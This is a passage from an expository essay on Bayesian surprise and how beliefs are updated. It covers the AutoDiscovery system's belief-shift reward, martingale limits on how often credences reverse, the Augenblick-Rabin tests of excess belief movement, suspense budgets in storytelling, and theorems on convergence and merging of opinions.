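*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition in a program that searches for scientific findings. The program, AutoDiscovery, gives a language model datasets without telling it what to look for. The model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data and interprets the results. AutoDiscovery rewards hypotheses whose tests shift the model's belief in them, and uses them as starting points for new ones.

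To measure the model's belief, the system prompts it many times to judge whether the hypothesis is true. The answers vary because language models generate text partly at random. The system treats the answers like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If k of n answers are "true", it describes the model's belief with a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a coin's bias, with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2). It then adds the test results to the prompt, repeats the question n more times, and combines the new answers with the old ones to get the posterior.

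The system counts a surprise when the average reaches or crosses 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues call this "surprisal", but it is unrelated to −log₂ P(D), so "belief shift" is a better name. They also calculate the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, but the search receives a reward of 1 for any belief shift and 0 otherwise, however large the divergence.

Adding the old answers to the new has an odd effect. Here are two possible changes of mind when the system asks ten times before the test and ten times after:

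| "True" answers before and after | Average belief before and after | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10, then 9 of 10 | 0.08, then 0.45 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 4 of 10, then 7 of 10 | 0.42, then 0.55 | 0.7 | 1 |

In the first case the model's answers go from unanimous disbelief to near-unanimous belief, but the ten old answers keep the average below 0.5. The system gives no reward for this reversal, yet it rewards the much milder change in the second row. The size of the divergence also depends on how many times the system queries the model. Using 100 queries instead of ten would make it much larger, even if the proportions of "true" answers stayed the same.

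Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses for each. AutoDiscovery's search divides its effort between lines of inquiry that have already produced belief shifts and ones it has hardly tried. It found 5% to 29% more belief shifts than other search methods, and came first on 17 of the datasets. This supports the search method, but it doesn't test whether belief shifts are the right thing to look for, because the other methods were looking for them too.

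Human ratings are more relevant. Three people with master's degrees or doctorates in science or technology judged each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. They found 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises surprising (95% confidence interval 63% to 71%). The figure was 11% when the system instead rewarded hypotheses that the model labeled surprising, 15% when it rewarded those labeled interesting, and 21% when it rewarded those labeled useful.

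Comparing the model's beliefs before and after a test agreed with human judgments far better than asking the model for its opinion. But the evaluation may have been unfair to the rival rewards, because their sample question, "is this hypothesis interesting to you?", doesn't mention the test result, and a dull hypothesis can have a startling result. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but some of them had little familiarity with the subject. Among the raters most familiar with it, the figure for AutoDiscovery was 62%. The raters also found the hypotheses interesting about equally often whichever reward produced them (73% to 76% of the time), so surprising findings were not especially interesting.

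### Surprised by the same thing twice

AutoDiscovery measured the model's prior for each hypothesis without showing it earlier findings, so different versions of one discovery could each count as surprising. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) corrected this by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results before measuring its prior.

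The number of surprises fell by about 37%, from an average of 85 to 53 in every 200 hypotheses. Of the original surprises, 53.5% disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared because the earlier findings sometimes led the model to expect the wrong result.

Experts in neuroscience and social science checked 50 hypotheses in each field. They gave their own beliefs after seeing the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results, which changed their minds in about half the cases. They judged that earlier findings already substantially implied 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had classed as surprising (30%) and 8 of the 32 in social science (25%). These shares are a little lower than the model's 37%, but the samples are small, and the appendix meant to describe the study contains only "TBA".

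Under the definition of Bayesian surprise, the posterior after each piece of evidence should become the prior for the next. The original AutoDiscovery system didn't do this. It was much like a viewer who forgets each frame of television snow as soon as she has seen it, and so finds every new frame as surprising as the first. Agarwal and colleagues warn, however, that letting the model remember may steer the search away from old hypotheses that deserve another look in light of stronger or conflicting evidence.

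Changing which hypotheses the system tested produced more real surprises, which correcting the reward alone had not done. The system skipped duplicates and hypotheses on which earlier findings had already greatly changed the model's belief, and it preferred hypotheses least like the ones it had already tried. Together, these changes produced about 31% more surprises that remained after the reminder.

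The follow-up also stopped using KL divergence to decide what counts as a surprise. It scores the model's answers from 0 for "definitely false" to 1 for "definitely true", and counts a result as surprising when the average score changes by at least 0.3. This rule catches the reversal that the first version missed but, like total variation distance, gives no extra weight to a belief that started near 0. Both versions reward a change in the model's beliefs, and people often agree that the results are surprising. Since neither version rewards a larger KL divergence more than a smaller one, their success supports treating surprise as a change of belief but hardly supports measuring that change in bits.

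## How often should a near-zero belief become near-certain?

Many of AutoDiscovery's surprises disappeared when its language model was given earlier findings. An ideal Bayesian's prior already reflects everything she has seen, which limits how many surprises she can expect.

The limit comes from a simple property of her credences. Before she makes an observation, each possible result E would leave her with some posterior. The average of these posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each result is, equals her prior:

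Σ P(E) × P(H | E) = Σ P(H and E) = P(H)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one of the results will occur. When the observer tosses the coin from the bag, she has a 0.5005 chance of seeing heads, which would raise her credence in the two-headed coin to 0.001998, and a 0.4995 chance of seeing tails, which would reduce it to 0. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.001, which is her original credence.

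Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example. The observer knows that the toss will change her credence, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average. If she expected tomorrow's evidence to raise her credence on average, she should raise it today. Ely and colleagues apply the same reasoning to murder mysteries. If a rational reader is 90% sure that the butler did it, the final chapter must prove him guilty 90% of the time.

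These averages use the observer's own probabilities. A friend who has seen that the coin has two heads can predict that the observer's credence in that hypothesis will rise with every toss.

### The limit on reversals

Let p be the observer's credence in a hypothesis now, and let r be the chance that it ever reaches some higher value q. When it first gets there, she thinks the hypothesis is true with probability at least q. The chance that she gets there and the hypothesis is true is therefore at least r × q. But this can't exceed p, the chance that the hypothesis is true at all, so

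r ≤ p/q

If a Bayesian gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.001, the chance that her probability ever reaches 0.99 is at most 0.00101, however long she collects evidence. This bound is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022).

Nearly all of these reversals would be correct. When her credence first reaches q, she thinks there is at most a 1 − q chance that the hypothesis is false, so the chance of getting there by mistake is at most (1 − q) × p/q. Dividing by 1 − p, the chance that the hypothesis is false to begin with, gives a second limit:

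chance of reaching q if the hypothesis is false ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − q)/q]

| Change in credence | Highest chance of it happening | Highest chance if the hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.111 | 1 in 81 |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 in 999 |
| 0.001 to 0.99 | 0.00101 | 1 in 98,901 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.001001 | 1 in 998,001 |
| 0.000001 to 0.99 | 0.00000101 | 1 in 99 million |

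We can also derive the second limit from the odds. If the coin is fair, each toss is equally likely to double the odds that it is two-headed or reduce them to 0, so on average the odds stay the same. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves in a more general setting that the odds against a true hypothesis are a martingale. For her credence to rise from 0.001 to 0.99, the odds must grow from 1:999 to 99:1, a 98,901-fold increase. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this is at most 1 in 98,901 if the coin is fair.

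This derivation uses the real chances of heads and tails, so the second limit holds even if the observer's prior is badly wrong. The first limit can fail if her prior is wrong. If half the coins in the bag were two-headed and she thought only one in a thousand was, her credence would reach 0.99 about half the time. The second limit also holds when a dishonest experimenter chooses when to stop. Even if he tosses a fair coin for years, planning to stop as soon as she is 99% convinced that it is two-headed, his chance of succeeding is less than 1 in 98,000.

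### A coin that meets the limit exactly

Twenty heads in a row take the observer's credence in the two-headed coin to 1,048,576/1,049,575, or about 0.99905. With that value as q, the second limit is

(1/999) × (999/1,048,576) = 1/1,048,576 = 2⁻²⁰

A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row with exactly that probability. The first limit is also exact. It gives 0.00100095, the 0.001 chance that the coin is two-headed plus the small chance that it is fair and lands heads twenty times in a row.

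The limits are exact here because a two-headed coin is certain to take her to this credence and she lands on it without overshooting. She overshoots a target of 0.99, because sixteen heads take her to 0.985 and seventeen to 0.992. A fair coin lands heads seventeen times in a row with probability 1 in 131,072, somewhat below the limit of 1 in 98,901. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* treats overshoot as a minor effect in practice, and notes that Ville's inequality can hold with equality for quantities that change continuously. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) extends the inequality to targets that rise over time and proves that, for each limit, some martingale meets it exactly.

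### Why reversals still happen every day

Hearing a stranger say "Mark Xu" raised a listener's credence in that name from one in a million to 0.952. Under the limit, the chance of this change is at most about 1.05 in a million, yet similar changes happen whenever people introduce themselves. The limit applies to each name separately. If there are a million equally probable names, each has about one chance in a million of becoming nearly certain, and one of them almost always does. When there are a great many hypotheses, the true one commonly goes from near-zero to near-certain, even though this rarely happens to a hypothesis picked in advance.

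For hypotheses picked in advance, the limit gives a rough check on a person's credences. Someone with a credence of 0.001 in each of a thousand unrelated hypotheses should expect no more than about one of those credences ever to reach 0.99. If five do, either she was too confident that the hypotheses were false or something with a probability below 0.4% has happened.

It is rarer still for a credence to rise from 0.001 to 0.99 and then fall back. When a credence falls from 0.99 to 0.001, the credence in the negation rises from 0.01 to 0.999, which has a chance of at most about 1%. An observer at 0.001 should therefore give at most a 1-in-98,901 chance to becoming 99% sure and later returning to 0.001.

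### Testing for too much movement

Few people record enough reversals for anyone to check them against these limits. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that also uses small changes in credence. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and uncertainty as x(1 − x), where x is her current credence. For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

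The proof takes a few lines. If her credence goes from x to y, then

(y − x)² − [x(1 − x) − y(1 − y)] = (2x − 1)(x − y)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages 0 because she already knows x, and the expected value of y is x since her credence is a martingale. This holds for every step, and when we add up the steps, the intermediate uncertainties cancel. If she starts at p and eventually learns the truth, her expected total movement is therefore p(1 − p), whatever kind of evidence she gets.

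Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with somebody who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the probability that both will land heads. She starts at 0.25. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 0.5 and then to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, she moves to 0 and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

One person's history of beliefs can be enough to cast doubt on her reasoning. With a prior of 0.5, a Bayesian's expected movement is at most 0.25, so the chance of movement of 5 or more is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin proved that the 5% limit also holds for a cutoff of about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is near 1.31. A person who starts at 0.5, drops to 0.2 and then swings six times between 0.2 and 0.8 has moved by 2.25.

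Too little movement is much harder to detect in a single history than too much. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and the chance of one is tiny each day. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 that he will win has an even chance of seeing that belief rise to 1 in steps so small that the sum of their squares is almost zero.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting

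Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large sets of probabilities. The ratio in the last column should be 1 for a Bayesian:

| Source | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting geopolitical events | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a website that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair, a betting market, during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.046 |

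The volunteers' credences moved 20% too much. Random reporting errors would add movement, but to explain the whole excess they would need a standard deviation of 0.13 at a credence of 0.5, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large. The excess also seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with movement in the second half. The volunteers earned money for taking part but not for accuracy, so people with money at stake might do better.

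Betfair's prices came close to passing. Once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small bets, the ratio fell to 1.012, although it was still 1.16 for American football. Fangraphs' estimates moved slightly too little. Its algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions in the past, and this method can discard information. If teams leading 2–0 always won but teams leading 2–1 won only 75% of the time, an algorithm that used only the score would drop from 100% to 75% when the other side scored, even though a team that had led 2–0 was still certain to win.

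A ratio above 1 means that credences tend to drift back towards 0.5. This can happen when people overreact to new evidence or give too little weight to the prior. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. This may partly explain the volunteers' result, since they followed questions through long stretches of minor news. It also suggests that people may be too slow to complete a real reversal, since going from 0.001 to 0.99 takes 16.6 bits of evidence.

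However, a high ratio doesn't prove that someone is updating incorrectly. Augenblick and Rabin assume a Bayesian whose prior matches the true frequency. If half the coins in the bag are two-headed and the observer gives each coin only a 0.001 chance of being two-headed, her average movement when she examines one is about 500 times what her prior implies, even though she applies Bayes' theorem perfectly. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Someone who ignores all evidence also never fails the test, because she has no movement and no fall in uncertainty.

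### Rationing plot twists

Ely and colleagues use the same equality to design entertainment. They call p(1 − p) a "budget of variance". An author can choose when to use it, but can't increase it without changing what the reader believes at the start. Ely told Dubner in *How to Create Suspense* that he sees entertainment as economizing on "a scarce resource, which is the ability to change someone's beliefs".

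Their theory covers suspense as well as surprise. Suspense is high when the reader's next credence could vary a lot. If each extra bit of suspense in a chapter adds less enjoyment than the last, an author who wants the most suspense should spread the budget evenly. With two possible endings and a prior of 0.5, there is only one way to do this. In chapter t of T, the reader's credence must be either ½(1 + √(t/T)) or 1 minus that. Usually the chapter confirms what she already suspects, but occasionally a twist sends her to the other side. For a novel of 100 chapters:

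| Chapter | Chance of a twist | Change in credence if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 0.55 to 0.43 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.65 to 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.85 to 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.9975 to 0 |

The twists become larger and rarer. In the last chapter, a reader who is 99.75% sure that the butler is guilty has a 0.25% chance of discovering that he is innocent, which is the most the limit on reversals allows.

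An author who instead wants the most surprise has to write some books with little of it. In a three-chapter story, the best plan starts the reader's belief at 0.5, and the first chapter moves it to 0.25 or 0.75. The second chapter is equally likely to settle the matter or to return her belief to 0.5, in which case the third chapter reveals the answer. Ely and colleagues measure surprise here by the absolute size of the changes in belief, so half the stories have a total surprise of 0.5 and the other half a total of 1.

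If only the exciting half were published, readers would learn to ignore the first clue, because the second chapter would always cancel it. Their credence would stay at 0.5 until the end, and every story would have a total surprise of 0.5. For the same reason, a television channel that shows only old matches with great comebacks can't surprise its regular viewers with a comeback.

There is some evidence that audiences care about these quantities. Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020), in *UNSCRIPTED DRAMA*, modeled almost 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English Premier League soccer and found that suspense, surprise and "shock" all influenced how many people watched. Shock is the difference between the current chances of each result and the chances before the match. It can remain high after beliefs have stopped moving, so viewers seem to remember what they expected before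 the match.

### Surprise runs out

Bayesian surprise, with the posterior first, has a budget too. Expected surprise equals the expected fall in entropy, and by the chain rule of information theory it adds up over a series of observations. Entropy can't fall below 0, so with discrete hypotheses

expected total surprise ≤ entropy of the prior

For the coin from the bag, the observer's total expected surprise is at most 0.0114 bits. She expects most of it to come from the first ten tosses and only about 0.00001 bits from all the tosses after the twentieth, even if she goes on forever. If she had 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, the limit would be 10 bits, so on average there could be no more than 100 occasions when she expected at least a tenth of a bit from her next observation.

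Computer scientists use this limit to predict how much a learning program will explore. In *Contextual Information-Directed Sampling* (2022), a program has k possible actions in each of M situations. There are k^M ways to assign an action to each situation, so the program's expected information gain about which way is best is at most M log₂ k bits. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) considers a program that sometimes hands control to a human mentor to explore. The probability that it does so is at most proportional to the expected information gain, so the limit on total information also limits exploration.

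The budget is useful only if the prior's entropy is finite. An observer with infinitely many hypotheses can spread her credence so thinly that its entropy is infinite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives information-seeking programs either a prior with finite entropy or a discount on future gains, because otherwise the total gain they are meant to maximize might be infinite.

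Entropy is also no limit when the hypotheses form a continuum, as they do for a coin that might have any bias, because it would take infinitely many bits to specify the bias exactly. Surprise then never runs out completely, but it becomes scarce. After n tosses, the observer typically knows the bias to within a margin proportional to 1/√n. Four times as many tosses halve the margin, which is worth one bit. If a model has k adjustable numbers, and its predictions change smoothly as they change, the expected total surprise grows like

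(k/2) log n

This formula uses natural logarithms. The nth observation adds about k/(2n), or 0.72k/n bits.

For an observer who starts with equal credence in every bias, the first toss has an expected surprise of 0.28 bits and the hundredth about 0.007. The first hundred tosses have an expected total of about 2.7 bits, and the first million about 9.4. Each doubling of the number of tosses adds only half a bit.

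Baldi and Itti also found that surprise falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Baldi derived this in his earlier paper for coin tosses and for measurements with normally distributed errors. When only the mean of the measurements is unknown, he gets a surprise of 1/(2(N + 1)) after N observations, which agrees with k/(2n) when k is 1. He put the prior first in the KL divergence, but the order hardly matters for such small changes of belief.

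The 1/n decline is an average, and single observations can differ widely from it. A measurement three standard deviations from its expected value produces about nine times the average surprise for that stage of learning. The 1/n rate also depends on a continuum of hypotheses. If the coin can only be fair or two-headed, the expected surprise eventually falls by roughly half with each toss, which is much faster than 1/n.

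### Settled beliefs can be false

A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges almost surely. For an observer's credence, this means that it settles on some value with probability 1 according to her own prior, but that value need not be 0 or 1. Suppose she wonders whether a coin came from the Denver mint, and coins from every mint have the same chance of landing heads. Her credence will stay the same however often she tosses the coin, so she will never be surprised or learn whether it came from Denver.

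She can also stop being surprised because she has become sure of something false. Baldi warned that a lack of surprise doesn't necessarily mean that the observer has a good model. Suppose she is convinced that a fair coin lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, she has about 71 bits of evidence for 60% over 90%. She will be almost certain of 60%, which is wrong, and further tosses will produce practically no Bayesian surprise.

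## When do beliefs converge to the truth, and how fast?

The observer who thought that a fair coin must land heads either 60% or 90% of the time could never have learned that it was fair, because she had ruled that out in advance. She is much more likely to learn the truth if one of her hypotheses is true and the hypotheses make different predictions.

### Two hypotheses

Suppose she gives credence 0.001 to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and 0.999 to the hypothesis that it is fair, and the coin really is biased. Each head multiplies her odds on the bias by 0.6/0.5, which adds 0.263 bits. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, which takes away 0.322 bits. A tail is slightly stronger evidence than a head, but tails are rarer, so on average she gains

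0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 = 0.029 bits per toss

This average is KL(biased‖fair), the KL divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions for a single toss.

The same reasoning proves convergence for any two hypotheses, provided that the observations are independent and come from the same process. After n observations, her log odds on the truth are her prior log odds plus the sum of n log likelihood ratios. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent repetitions of a random quantity almost surely approaches its expected value, which here is KL(true‖false). So

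log odds after n observations ≈ prior log odds + n × KL(true‖false)

KL divergence is positive unless the two hypotheses give every outcome the same probability. When it is positive, the evidence grows without limit and eventually outweighs any finite prior log odds, so her credence in the truth tends to 1.

The formula also gives the waiting time, which is the number of bits she needs divided by the number she gains per observation. This table compares four coins with a fair one:

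| True chance of heads | Bits per toss | Tosses from 0.001 to 0.5 | From 0.001 to 0.99 | From one in a million to 0.5 | From one in a million to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 20 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 19 | 31 | 38 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 343 | 571 | 686 | 914 |
| 0.51 | 0.00029 | 34,500 | 57,500 | 69,100 | 92,000 |

A tiny prior delays convergence surprisingly little. For the 60% coin, making the prior a thousand times smaller adds 343 tosses, or about 34 for each halving. The difference between the hypotheses affects the speed of convergence far more. A bias of one percentage point provides only a hundredth as much evidence per toss as a bias of ten points.

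These figures assume average luck. After 571 tosses of the 60% coin, the log odds of an observer who started with a probability of 0.001 for the bias average 6.6 bits, with a standard deviation of 6.8 bits. About one time in six, she will still think the coin is more likely to be fair. To have a 95% chance of being at least 99% sure of the bias, she needs about 1,100 tosses.

We saw that a Bayesian with credence 0.001 in a hypothesis gives herself at most about one chance in a thousand of ever reaching credence 0.99. But if the hypothesis is true and she can keep testing it, she will almost certainly reach it. Such reversals are rare because few hypotheses that start at 0.001 are true, not because the evidence for them would be too weak. No single toss of the 60% coin can produce more than about 0.009 bits of Bayesian surprise, so she can change her mind completely without any one toss surprising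 her much.

### A limit on wrong predictions

Coin tosses are independent once we fix the coin's bias, but most sequences, such as daily weather or the letters in a sentence, are not. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reviews a result that doesn't need independence. Suppose that an observer has a list of hypotheses, possibly an infinite one, and gives the true one a prior of w. We compare each of her forecasts with the forecast of someone who knows the truth, and measure her error by the KL divergence of her forecast from the true probabilities. Over all the observations she will ever make, her expected total error is at most

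log₂(1/w) bits

The proof is short. Her probability for any sequence of data is a weighted average of the probabilities her hypotheses give it, and the true hypothesis contributes w times the sequence's true probability. The true probability is therefore at most 1/w times hers. On average, her errors add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to hers, so their expected total is at most log(1/w).

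For the 60% coin and a prior of 0.001, the limit is 9.97 bits. At first she predicts heads with probability 0.5001 and loses about 0.029 bits per toss. At that rate, she would reach the limit after 343 tosses. Her total loss over an infinite future is therefore no more than if she treated the coin as fair for 343 tosses and then learned the truth.

If the coin is two-headed, Hutter's argument shows that the probabilities she gives to tails, added up over every toss, total at most the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. The actual total is about 5.2, because she gives tails a probability of nearly one half for the first several tosses and then quickly lowers that probability toward zero.

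She can predict well without identifying the true hypothesis. If she also wonders whether the coin came from the Denver mint, her credence about the mint will never change, but her forecasts of the tosses will still become accurate. When the hypotheses form a continuum, her total error can grow without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of observations, so her average error per observation still tends to 0.

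### Many hypotheses

Statisticians call a prior consistent if it leads to the truth in this way. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) traces the first such result to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage used such a result to defend Bayesian methods against critics who thought them too subjective for science. As Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues describe it in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, his theorem applies to investigators who have different priors but agree on a finite list of hypotheses. Each of them gives every hypothesis a credence strictly between 0 and 1, and they all see the same random samples. With a large enough sample, the probability that they are all nearly certain of the true hypothesis is as close to 1 as we like.

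Savage needed only the weak law of large numbers, under which the average of a large sample is probably close to its expected value. Under the strong law, the average almost surely gets close and then stays close as the sample grows without limit. The strong law requires countable additivity, the assumption that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities add up in the same way as those of finitely many. Most of the later theorems also rely on this assumption.

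The American mathematician Joseph Doob had already dealt with infinitely many hypotheses in 1949, including a continuum such as every possible bias of a coin. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof, because Doob's own was "hardly even a sketch". The theorem requires independent observations from a single process, identifiable hypotheses (no two give the same probabilities to all possible data), and some mild technical conditions. The observer's credence then almost surely concentrates around the true hypothesis, however small a region around it we choose.

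Her credence that the bias lies in a given range is a martingale, so it settles on the credence she would have if she could see the whole infinite sequence. That sequence would reveal the bias, since the frequency of heads almost surely tends to it. Her credence must therefore settle on 1 if the bias is in the range and on 0 if it isn't. Miller notes that most of the work goes into proving the technical point that probability theory applies to the rule for getting from the sequence to the true hypothesis.

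### Almost surely, according to whom?

Doob's theorem allows two kinds of failure, each with probability 0 under a different probability function. The first comes from extremely unrepresentative data. A fair coin could land heads a third of the time forever, and any reasonable observer would conclude that it was biased. This has probability 0 under the true hypothesis, and no method of learning could guard against it.

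The other kind of failure is more serious. The observer may fail to discover some hypotheses even from ordinary data, and the theorem guarantees only that her own prior gives those hypotheses a total probability of 0. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair would never learn that it had a different bias, but she satisfies the theorem because she gives all the other biases together a credence of 0. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a prior like hers to warn that the exception is "less harmless than it might initially seem".

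Miller replies that the objection shows only that the theorem isn't much use for badly chosen priors. If the observer gives some credence to every interval of possible biases, the exceptions can't fill even the shortest interval. But he concedes that the theorem doesn't show whether any particular bias is an exception. A hypothesis with a positive prior can't be one, since all the exceptions together have a prior of 0. The uncertainty is therefore about hypotheses with a prior of 0, but on a continuum this includes every exact bias.

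According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), Doob's theorem may be all that a Bayesian needs, but a frequentist needs more, because frequentists judge a method by how it performs whichever hypothesis is true. The statistician David Freedman proved a result of this kind in 1963 for processes with a finite number of possible outcomes, such as coin tosses and dice rolls. As Belot (2013) states it in *Bayesian Orgulity*, beliefs that start from a prior converge to a hypothesis with probability 1, if that hypothesis is true, exactly when the hypothesis is in the prior's support. A hypothesis is in the support when the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of it, however small.

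An example shows why it is enough for the prior to give positive probability to hypotheses near the truth. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is 0.6. On average, each toss lowers the log-likelihood of hypotheses between 0.59 and 0.61 by at most about 0.0003 bits relative to the true hypothesis, and that of hypotheses below 0.55 or above 0.65 by at least 0.0073 bits. The evidence therefore favors the nearby hypotheses over the distant ones by an average of at least 0.007 bits per toss. Even if the observer gave the nearby group a prior probability of only one in a million, it would become as probable as the distant group after about 2,800 tosses, and its relative probability would keep growing.

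If an observer spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases of a coin, every bias is in her support. After seeing 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, she will be about 95% sure that the bias is between 0.57 and 0.63. After 60,000 heads in 100,000 tosses, that range shrinks to between 0.597 and 0.603. Her credence that the bias is exactly 0.6 is always 0, so "certainty about the truth" has to mean certainty that the bias lies within any margin we choose around the true value. If the number of possible outcomes is infinite, the truth must still be in the observer's support for her beliefs to converge to it, but that is no longer enough to guarantee convergence.

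### Claims that no finite evidence can settle

An observer can also have credences about the data themselves, such as a credence that the tails will eventually stop. No finite number of tosses could prove or refute this claim. But by a theorem of the French mathematician Paul Lévy, her credence in any claim whose truth depends only on the complete infinite sequence almost surely tends to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. The tosses needn't be independent, and she needs no hypotheses about chances. A more general form of the theorem covers numerical estimates as well as credences. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024) call this form a cornerstone of Bayesian epistemology in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*.

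We can use the limit on reversals to prove Lévy's result for a single claim A about the infinite sequence. Some claim B about a finite number of tosses matches A so closely that her credence that exactly one of them is true is one in a million. Once she has seen those tosses, she knows whether B is true. Her credence in a mismatch might still rise as she sees more, but the chance that it ever reaches 0.001 is at most one in a thousand. So with a probability of about 99.9%, her credence in A stays from then on within 0.001 of 1 if A is true, or of 0 if A is false. By choosing a B that matches A more closely, we can bring both the margin and the chance of failure as near to 0 as we like.

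Every probability in this proof is the observer's own. If she is certain that the coin is fair but it lands heads forever, she will always remain certain that it will eventually land tails. This failure is consistent with the theorem because she gave that sequence a probability of 0.

In 1982, the logicians Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar theorem for the sentences of a formal language that contains arithmetic and some empirical terms. Their main condition is that the evidence separates the possible worlds, which means that if two worlds differ in what the empirical terms apply to, the observer will eventually receive evidence that differs between them. With prior probability 1, her credence in each sentence then tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem covers scientific laws with quite complicated logical forms, but not rival theories that agree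 about every possible observation, because no evidence separates them.

### Merging of opinions

If two people both converge to the truth, they also end up agreeing with each other, but they may disagree more before they agree. Suppose that one observer gives the 60% coin a prior of 0.001 and another gives it one in a million, the only alternative is a fair coin, and the coin really is biased. With average luck, their credences go as follows:

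| Tosses | Prior 0.001 | Prior one in a million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 343 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 515 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 686 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 914 | 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

At the start, both observers are nearly sure that the coin is fair. After seeing the same 515 tosses, one is nearly sure that it is biased and the other is still nearly sure that it is fair. The first observer's odds that the coin is biased are always about 1,001 times the second's. Their credences come together only because this ratio makes almost no difference once both credences are near 1.

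In 1962 the American statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general theorem about agreement, which compares two people's probabilities for future events and does not refer to a true hypothesis. Suppose that whenever Bob gives a claim about the infinite sequence of data a probability of 0, Alice does too. Alice should then be certain that, as they see the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any claim about the future will tend to 0. If they agree about which claims have probability 0, Bob should be certain of this too. Cisewski and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires both people's probabilities to be countably additive.

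The condition requires more than agreeing on which finite runs of observations are possible. Suppose Alice is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and Bob is certain that it is fair. Both consider every finite run of heads and tails possible, so neither will ever see a result they had ruled out. But Alice gives probability 1 to the claim that the frequency of heads will tend to 60%, while Bob gives it probability 0. However many tosses they see, Alice will forecast a 60% chance of heads on the next toss and Bob will forecast 50%.

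Suppose instead that Bob starts with equal credence in every bias. He still gives probability 0 to a frequency of exactly 60%, so Blackwell and Dubins's condition still fails, and he and Alice will never agree about this claim. But they do come to agree about the next toss. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, Bob's probability for another head is 601/1,002, or 0.5998. This is an example of weak merging, which requires two people to agree only about the next observation. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied it in the 1990s.

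Kalai and Lehrer used merging to explain how players of an infinitely repeated game might learn to predict each other. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) reports Kalai and Lehrer's result that rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. The players' beliefs must satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, which means they give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually in play.

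Merging is also a reply to the complaint that a Bayesian's conclusions depend on an arbitrary prior. Huttegger and colleagues suggest that agreement between people is arguably the best available proxy for objectivity. The reply is good only for people who already agree about what is possible and what each hypothesis predicts. Even then, agreement is only a proxy, because people can agree on something false. Two observers who are convinced that a fair coin lands heads either 60% or 90% of the time will soon wrongly agree on 60%, whatever their priors.

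### Which sequences lead to the truth?

The theorems of Doob and Lévy guarantee that the exceptions to convergence have probability 0 but do not identify them. In their 2024 paper, Huttegger and colleagues identify the exceptions for observers whose priors a computer could calculate. They use the theory of algorithmic randomness, which defines when an individual sequence looks random according to a given prior.

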